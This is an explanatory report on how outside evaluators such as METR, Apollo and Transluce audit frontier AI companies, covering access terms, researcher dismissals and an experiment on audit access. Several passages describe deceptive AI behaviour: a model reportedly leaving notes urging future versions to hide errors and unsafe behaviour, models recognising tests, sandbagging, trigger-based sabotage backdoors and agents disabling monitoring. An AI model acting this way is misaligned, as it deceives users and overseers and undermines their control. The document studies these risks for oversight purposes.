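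METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report because of evidence other than Anthropic's, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to cover them. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR again found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

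This is a good reason to hire a reviewer who also does experiments. A reviewer with only the company's document could have said that the case was weak, but not whether the risk was low anyway. However, "The argument fails, but we agree with the conclusion" is easy to shorten to "METR agrees", and the company then has less reason to repair the argument.

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It included a new threshold for the automation of AI research and Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models. METR had complained about overconfidence,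 but newer and more capable models would have been reason enough to raise the misalignment rating.

METR reviewed the two parts of the August report separately, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

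The review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November and was part of a much larger study. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold of this kind is meant to give warning while the risk is still low, so the disagreement about it matters even though METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk.

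The extra access gave METR better evidence than readers could see. In its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR's researchers were in a much better position to judge the company in November than in May, but the public had to take more of their judgement on trust.

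### What a dishonest company could get away with

Anthropic appears to have cooperated with these reviews, and METR found weak arguments and a miscounted answer but no fraud. A company that set out to mislead its reviewers would be a much harder test of this kind of audit.

In a joint assessment like the Frontier Risk Report, METR runs the models itself, so a company can't easily persuade it that a model is bad at hacking if METR has seen the model hack something. But the company could hand over a weaker model and claim it was its best. Without something like testing inside encrypted hardware, METR would have little direct proof that the model it tested was the one the company's staff were using. Assessing several companies at once helps because METR might notice that one company's model seemed weaker than the others, but this could also mean that the company was behind its competitors.

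Information about training and safeguards is harder still to check. METR concluded that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because companies described their models' architecture and said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR tested part of this by measuring how well models performed without written reasoning, but it could not test what a company had intended during training. It had attacked the monitoring system from the inside only at Anthropic, so its evidence about monitoring at the other three companies was probably weaker.

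A reviewer who works from a company's own report is easier to deceive. The reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and, with enough access, whether the company has summarised that evidence correctly. But the company wrote the argument and chose most of the evidence, so it could leave out an alarming test result and the remaining argument might still be sound. METR's checklist helps a little, because a company that wants to hide something must give a false answer to a direct question, and interviews may require several employees to repeat it. This makes deception riskier, but someone still has to detect the false answer.

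Even an honest company can leave out problems it doesn't know about. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. METR's reviews covered other risks, but nobody could have found this gap by reading an earlier report, because Anthropic had not yet noticed it. An auditor would have had to test the filters or inspect their records.

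In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, writing in a personal capacity, makes a more basic objection to reviews of this kind, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would prefer outside investigators to choose their own hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. The Frontier Risk Report is closer to this ideal than the reviews, because METR set the question. Other scientists would still have to trust METR not to lie, as Cotra accepts, and METR would have to trust the companies about whatever it could not test.

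Reviews can also have the same selection bias as the silent exit. Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company vetoed a damning one, no published statement would tell readers. By November, METR had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered.

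Anthropic also does not have to keep inviting reviewers. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the safety policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive, public external review, and that the company can change the policy at any time. METR has endorsed Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk in all five reviews. It may well have been right each time, but nobody has yet seen how the arrangement works when METR concludes that the risk is high.

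## What can evaluators placed inside a company see and do?

METR's reviews of Anthropic each started from a document the company had already written. Embedded evaluators have a better chance of finding a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised on 12 September 2026 to let such evaluators in, and they have since done so in rather different ways.

### The September pledges

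The Hugging Face break-in alarmed people well outside the field. It contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who left with dire warnings about where the technology was heading, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the growing concern with an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. They suit the plan because only insiders can check a company's claim that it is slowing down.

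Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the same day that his company would follow. He promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Neither promise settled the details, and negotiations with the evaluators ran into October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies wanted significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This conflict is hard to avoid, because the details of how a company trains a model may be both among its most valuable secrets and some of the best evidence about the model's risks. On 14 October METR proposed its own conditions, including private interviews with staff and openness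 about any limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day in *An update on independent evaluators*.

### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models do what their developers intend). METR can write about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes.

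Evaluators cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, but this seems unlikely to stop them from answering most questions about a model's behaviour. The third exclusion, model architecture, matters more. METR had to rely on the companies' statements about it in the Frontier Risk Report, and evaluators inside a company would be well placed to check such statements. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak, since the evaluators may also work for its competitors, but Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

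The same worry explains why the six work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers working on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but makes it hard for the team to ask a colleague who knows OpenAI's systems whether something odd at Anthropic is normal elsewhere.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR, including Faculty, are at an early stage. It was also in talks with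 Hugging Face in October.

Anthropic says it wants evaluation arrangements to include expertise, real independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. An evaluator in the lowest tier lacks at least the freedom to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

The company compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it accepts that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Krell thinks six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they have to read everything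 an employee can see and will spend most of their time keeping up. The August investigation at OpenAI gives some support to this view, since three investigators couldn't read even the transcripts of a single incident. Six people with a longer stay can do a lot more than three people with six days, but they will have to leave most of the company's work unexamined, and readers will need to know which parts.

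### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements in a post on 16 November. ITPro reported that OpenAI promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task. Most of the details of the OpenAI terms in the table below come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, which quotes much of the post, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

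| | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Team size | Not reported | Six | Not reported | Six | Not reported | Not reported |
| Models and records | Not reported | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, with the exclusions above | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data and results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
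| Staff and internal messages | Not reported | Staff may share as with colleagues; access to internal tools | Staff access not reported; no Slack | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; no Slack | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; no Slack | Staff access not reported; no Slack |
| Question assigned | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Are four claims about covert misbehaviour true? | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good and broad enough? | How can OpenAI monitor, debug and improve its training runs? |

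METR's task at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic or human scorer rewards the attempts that go well. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it, search the records freely and design experiments to draw out bad behaviour. It can also question versions of the model saved at different stages of the run. This is clearly better access than METR had in August, when it could read what the main model behind the break-in had done but couldn't run the model.

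The difference matters because training can hide a problem as well as remove it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes investigating whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If an early checkpoint schemes openly and a later one doesn't, an evaluator who can question both has a chance of finding out whether the later model has improved or only hides its scheming better.

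OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment covers less than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed to a second assessment, of the company's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests more than its models. OpenAI runs these tests on models late in training and uses them to support its claims that the models are safe, so a gap in the tests could undermine many reassuring results at once. The longer assessment intended for 2027 would also include information about how the results influence release decisions, which would bring Transluce closer to auditing OpenAI's conduct. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four initial assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

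### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research will look for what it calls subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for example by weakening the controls on its own future versions. It has turned this broad worry into four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
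4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high score more likely, so a model that conceals a mistake and still scores well learns to conceal mistakes. Apollo will see the code, data and training results, along with the rewards and the available reasoning, so it can look for deceptive attempts that scored well. It can also query checkpoints to see how the deception developed.

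OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An assessor would want to know how often the model did this, whether the scorer rewarded it, and whether the finished model still did it.

Outside evaluators have traditionally tested the second claim. It is weak on its own because a model may recognise the test, as earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed. Evidence about the model's training can help show whether a clean result reflects good behaviour.

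Evidence from internal use also helps, because the models are doing real work there. But the third claim depends on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts means little if a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces. If Apollo finds that such reasoning would usually be detectable, a clean record of internal use becomes much stronger evidence.

This scope is well specified because each claim could turn out to be false, and it is fairly clear what evidence would count against it. The claims are much more precise than the company statements that Ajeya Cotra complained about. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess. But Apollo and OpenAI could still disagree about whether GPT-5.6 Sol's notes to its successors are subversion or just an undesirable habit, so it would help if they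 agreed on a definition of subversion before looking at the evidence.

The claims also sound broader than the assessment. According to UA.News, Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and specific periods, so a finding that "the models" have not attempted subversion will apply only to those models during those periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or the protection of its intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find that promise hard to enforce, because a record that embarrasses OpenAI might also contain a trade secret.

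### Goodfire's work is closer to consulting

Goodfire's task is the most loosely described. Its researchers will use the company's own software to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models, and will help monitor training runs, fix undesired behaviour and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's research staff, who will use them to make improvements.

An auditor works for people who have to decide whether to trust a company, even when the company pays or hosts the auditor, while a consultant works for the company itself. If Goodfire finds a dangerous tendency in a model during training, it can help remove it. Publication is a by-product of that work, which can succeed without anyone outside hearing about the tendency. Apollo would have to report the same tendency as evidence against one of its claims.

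If Goodfire helped train a model, it would also be poorly placed to assess that model later, because it would be checking its own work. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, even apart from OpenAI's reported commercial interest in Goodfire, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. Both points seem right. Interpretability might reveal things that a model neither does in tests nor writes in its reasoning, and the people training the model can act on them quickly. The work is useful for safety, but it gives the public little reason to count Goodfire as a fourth independent check on OpenAI.

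### Do OpenAI's assessors have "employee-like access"?

Many AI safety researchers thought that OpenAI fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

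Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and criticises OpenAI for giving every assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its tone calls for some caution, but the terms it describes largely match Apollo's own announcement. Apollo has said it needs employee-level access, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*, and calls the pilot an "ambitious first step".

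OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors are getting access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims in question.

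Nobody has established a standard for what a resident assessor may see. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, is about designing sound tests of models and not about assessors' access. By November, though, OpenAI had two fairly clear examples to follow. METR had said in October that evaluators would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have, and Anthropic had already given METR something close to this.

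"Employee-like" access is meaningful even without an industry standard. OpenAI employs people who study alignment, and it knows what they can read and whom they can talk to. An assessor who does the same job without Slack, and can talk only to approved colleagues, has less access than they do. OpenAI's reply doesn't explain why the company hasn't done what Altman said it would do, though it would be a good explanation for not following best practice.

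In OpenAI's defense, few employees at a large company can see everything, and someone assigned to one training run might work much as METR will. For a technical question such as whether a scorer rewarded deception, checkpoints and training data are probably more useful than office conversation.

Access to staff and internal messages matters most for questions about the organisation. For example, OpenAI missed a warning in May, before the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider who studied only the model would not learn of such a failure. An evaluator who could read the messages of the team that noticed the problem, or talk to its members over lunch, might have learned of it in time to help.

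It will soon be fairly easy to judge whether the assessors actually get deeper access, because OpenAI and METR have to agree on the scope of the monitoring assessment, and OpenAI has said it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI is retreating, because its post presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which six companies signed in the autumn, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He still thinks the programme is much better than nothing and that the four assessors are good choices.

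### Three dismissals

Access to employees does little to help evaluators if the employees are afraid to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak describes what happened. He learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard walked him out of the building. He says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was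 losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni gives a similar account. He says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The three researchers say in a joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

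OpenAI says that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it dismissed them for a breach of trust. It denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details of what they had done, but said its work required a high degree of trust. KJZZ reports that OpenAI also agreed with the letter's recommendations that it keep working with outside researchers and keep models' behaviour open to monitoring.

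Outsiders can't tell who is right. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, so OpenAI's silence about the details isn't strong evidence against it, and the three researchers have an interest in their own version. Both sides agree that the dispute was about how information was handled, and the researchers say the information went to outside safety groups.

For the people still at OpenAI, this may matter more than the truth about the three. An employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over his contacts with METR, and can't find out which rule he broke, has good reason to say less to the next assessor. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The three say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Their account is the main evidence of such an effect so far, and they have a grievance.

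OpenAI's approved list could help or hurt. Employees on the list have explicit permission to talk, which Korbak may have thought he had. But everyone else now knows that OpenAI will hear about it if they approach an assessor, and an employee with something awkward to report may well not be on the list. The private interviews that METR proposed in October would solve more of the problem, as long as OpenAI couldn't work out who said what.

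All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalls that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR altogether, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI named six weeks later.

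### What deep access has turned up

Neither programme has produced much to judge it by. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains nothing from the embedded team at Anthropic. The OpenAI agreements are newer still, and Apollo announced its pilot without giving a starting date.

METR's 11-week study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best indication of what such teams might find. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, ETV Bharat reported. But it relied on similar access, including interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

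According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR has previously found such estimates unreliable, but the benchmark scores don't depend on them.

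An outsider could not have reached this result with the same confidence, because three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October were unreleased. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. That argument no longer holds when the unreleased models are included.

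According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected the study to find a substantial acceleration. He was not surprised, because the companies had been saying much the same for months. But until METR confirmed the acceleration from internal data, the public had mostly had to rely on the companies' claims.

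## How much access does a sound audit need?

METR could measure how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating only because it had scores for unreleased models. Evaluators want more access of this kind, and companies worry that it will expose their secrets. Until recently, neither side had much evidence about how much any kind of access improves an audit.

The best-known statement of the evaluators' case is *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, restates much of the argument. An evaluator with black-box access, who can only send questions and read answers, can try just a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which techniques the evaluator happens to use. Black-box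 methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. If a model sabotages code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, a black-box evaluator has to guess the phrase, while someone who can see how the model's internal parts affect its output can search for it more effectively.

Casper and colleagues also addressed the worry about leaks. A company can let evaluators analyse a model's internals through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave its servers. Evaluators could also work in a secure room like those governments use for classified material, an idea Apollo Research mentions in its summary of the paper.

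Apollo Research warns that models can recognise when they are being tested. This has strengthened the case for giving auditors more than black-box access, because a black-box tester sees only how a model behaves under test. Charnock and colleagues think access to a model's activations (the values it computes internally while producing an answer) may help evaluators notice when it is underperforming on purpose.

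All this shows that deeper access makes more methods possible, but not how much each increase in access adds or whether an auditor could get the same result through an arrangement the company minds less.

### Trading access for data

Most earlier experiments compared only two levels of access. In one, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team with only black-box access failed. In another, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that didn't. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites both results and then varies access, data and compute together.

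The researchers replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer an audit question from the parts of the model it could access. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the numerical scores behind the output, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers also varied data, the number of queries or transcripts the probe could use, and compute, the number of parameters (weights) in the probe. They ran every combination of access, data and compute 64 times, with different random choices each time.

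| Audit question | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

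A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. In this experiment, its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues measured the average error in the probe's estimate of this gap. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little reason to examine the model's internals.

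The second task simulated a dishonest developer. The researchers replaced the classifier's answer to one input with its answer to a similar input, for which it had reached the opposite conclusion with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by its chance of rating a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

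With access only to the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute it had. On average across all amounts of data and compute, access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries improved the results up to about 100 per model.

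The access an auditor needs also depends on how well the developer cheats. In a cruder version of this test, the researchers did not match the confidence of the two answers, and the probe caught nearly every swap from the numerical score alone.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled lies and honest replies from language models. The model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a simple statement was true. In one transcript, Llama told the user that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction, and used the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

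Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers, but only about 0.06 when it had access to at least one. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The best results needed both access and data. With access to one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average score was 0.98.

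Auditors can use these results to work out how much of one resource makes up for the lack of another. A level curve joins all the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. On Gemma, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and the model's log-probabilities (which show how likely the model thought each word of its reply was) scored 0.932. A probe that also had access to one hidden layer, but only 100 transcripts, scored 0.930. These combinations lie on almost the same level curve, so a company that refused to show a hidden layer of Gemma could have made up for it by providing 30 times as many transcripts.

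The exchange rate was very different for the other models:

| Model | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, without hidden layers | Transcripts needed without hidden layers to match 100 with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 | Just under 1,000 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 | About 3,000 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 | More than 3,000 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 | More than 3,000 |

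*Scores are averages for the largest probe in the experiment.*

A company and an auditor could in principle use such a curve to negotiate access, as Goyal and colleagues suggest. But they would need the curve for the model being audited, and measuring it requires the full access that the company is reluctant to give. If they used Mistral's curve to audit Qwen, the auditor would get far too little access.

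The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, a model answered a dangerous question differently than it would in a neutral setting. On those lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts made the probes that could see hidden layers slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lies, probably because those probes had learned the peculiarities of lies told on instruction. For a real auditor this is a more serious problem than the exchange rate, since nobody has collected and labelled the lies that matter most in a closed system.

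### Where the simulation stops

Goyal and colleagues needed to know the right answer in every case to train and score their probes, and an auditor who already knew the answers wouldn't need an audit. Two of their three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used benchmark data. Better probes might also do more with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum for what is achievable.

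A human auditor can choose each question based on the last answer, read internal documents and talk to staff. The experiment doesn't cover any of this, or access to training data and model weights.

The finding that compute matters little for lie detection is the least likely to carry over to real audits. In the experiment, compute meant the size of a probe far smaller than the model, whereas a real audit uses most of its compute to run the model and sometimes to train it further. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a case in which the company asked outsiders to review its methods and evidence instead of running their own tests. The tests were large worst-case experiments, and few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure for them. An auditor with full access to a model but no means of running it at scale might also be limited to reviewing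 the company's methods and evidence.

### What 1,300 clean transcripts can show

About half the transcripts in the lie-detection experiment contained lies. Auditors of a closed system are usually looking for something much rarer, and they may read many transcripts without finding one case.

Suppose an auditor draws 1,300 transcripts at random from a company's records and finds no case of some behaviour, such as an AI agent disabling its own monitoring. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing 1,300 clean transcripts is (1 − p)¹³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/1,300, or 0.23%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.23%. For other large samples with no cases, the auditor can approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of transcripts.

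If the company's agents do a million tasks a month, a rate just under 0.23% would still mean about 2,300 cases a month. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 random transcripts with no case among them. Only AI systems could read that many, and the auditor would need the compute to run them.

The calculation also holds only if the auditor recognises every case. If the readers, human or AI, notice only half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.46%. A model that hides its misbehaviour well could raise the limit much further, and the auditor might not know by how much.

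The limit doesn't hold if the company chose the sample, even if it didn't lie or pick transcripts to look good. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and 1% of them show the behaviour. Its monitoring system has flagged 95% of those cases, and the company withholds the flagged transcripts because they contain sensitive security details. The auditor then draws 1,300 at random from the rest. Only about one in 2,000 of these remaining transcripts shows the behaviour, so the auditor has a roughly even chance of finding no cases and reporting a rate below 0.23%, when the true rate is 1%.

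For this kind of question, an auditor who can draw 1,300 transcripts from a complete list is better placed than one who receives 100,000 that the company selected. The roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood read in August don't support such a limit either, or show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave in general, because OpenAI selected them for their link to the incident.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

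Companies and evaluators have no common vocabulary to describe how much access an audit involved. In January 2026, two groups each proposed a scale. Charnock and colleagues designed theirs for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, partly to define the "appropriate" access that an EU code of practice calls for. Their scale has three levels, each including everything in the one below.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
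|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Query the model before release, including checkpoints and versions without safety training; read its chain of thought; turn its safety filters on and off | Fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | See and change its internal workings; inspect and test the filters separately |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, the company's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | How the company ran its own tests; non-public settings and tool configurations | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; rules on staff access |
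| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | An even larger jump, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues treat the lowest level of access as the minimum for leading models, but it is more demanding than it looks. In 2025, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly offer the middle level already. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, though Goodfire's "deep access" at OpenAI may since have changed that.

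Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's chain of thought as black-box access, while other writers call it grey-box. A company and an auditor who agree on "grey-box access" may therefore mean different things, and a list of permitted actions would be clearer.

Charnock and colleagues also write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", which seems to conflict with the exchange rates that Goyal and colleagues found. For example, an evaluator might find a backdoor by looking inside the model but would probably miss it from outside, even with the full training data. They accept that some trades are possible, such as using log-probabilities to partly make up for a short visit, because they give a steadier estimate from fewer samples. The experiments suggest that whether data can replace access depends on the question. No amount of data could replace access when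 the probe had to detect a developer swapping answers, but access hardly mattered for measuring the fairness gap. An auditor who needs only a fairness estimate has little reason to insist on the highest level of access.

Brundage and colleagues propose the other scale, which uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading models. At this level, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation.

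At each higher AAL, the auditor takes less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so nobody can currently rule out such deception at a leading AI company, however much access its auditors have.

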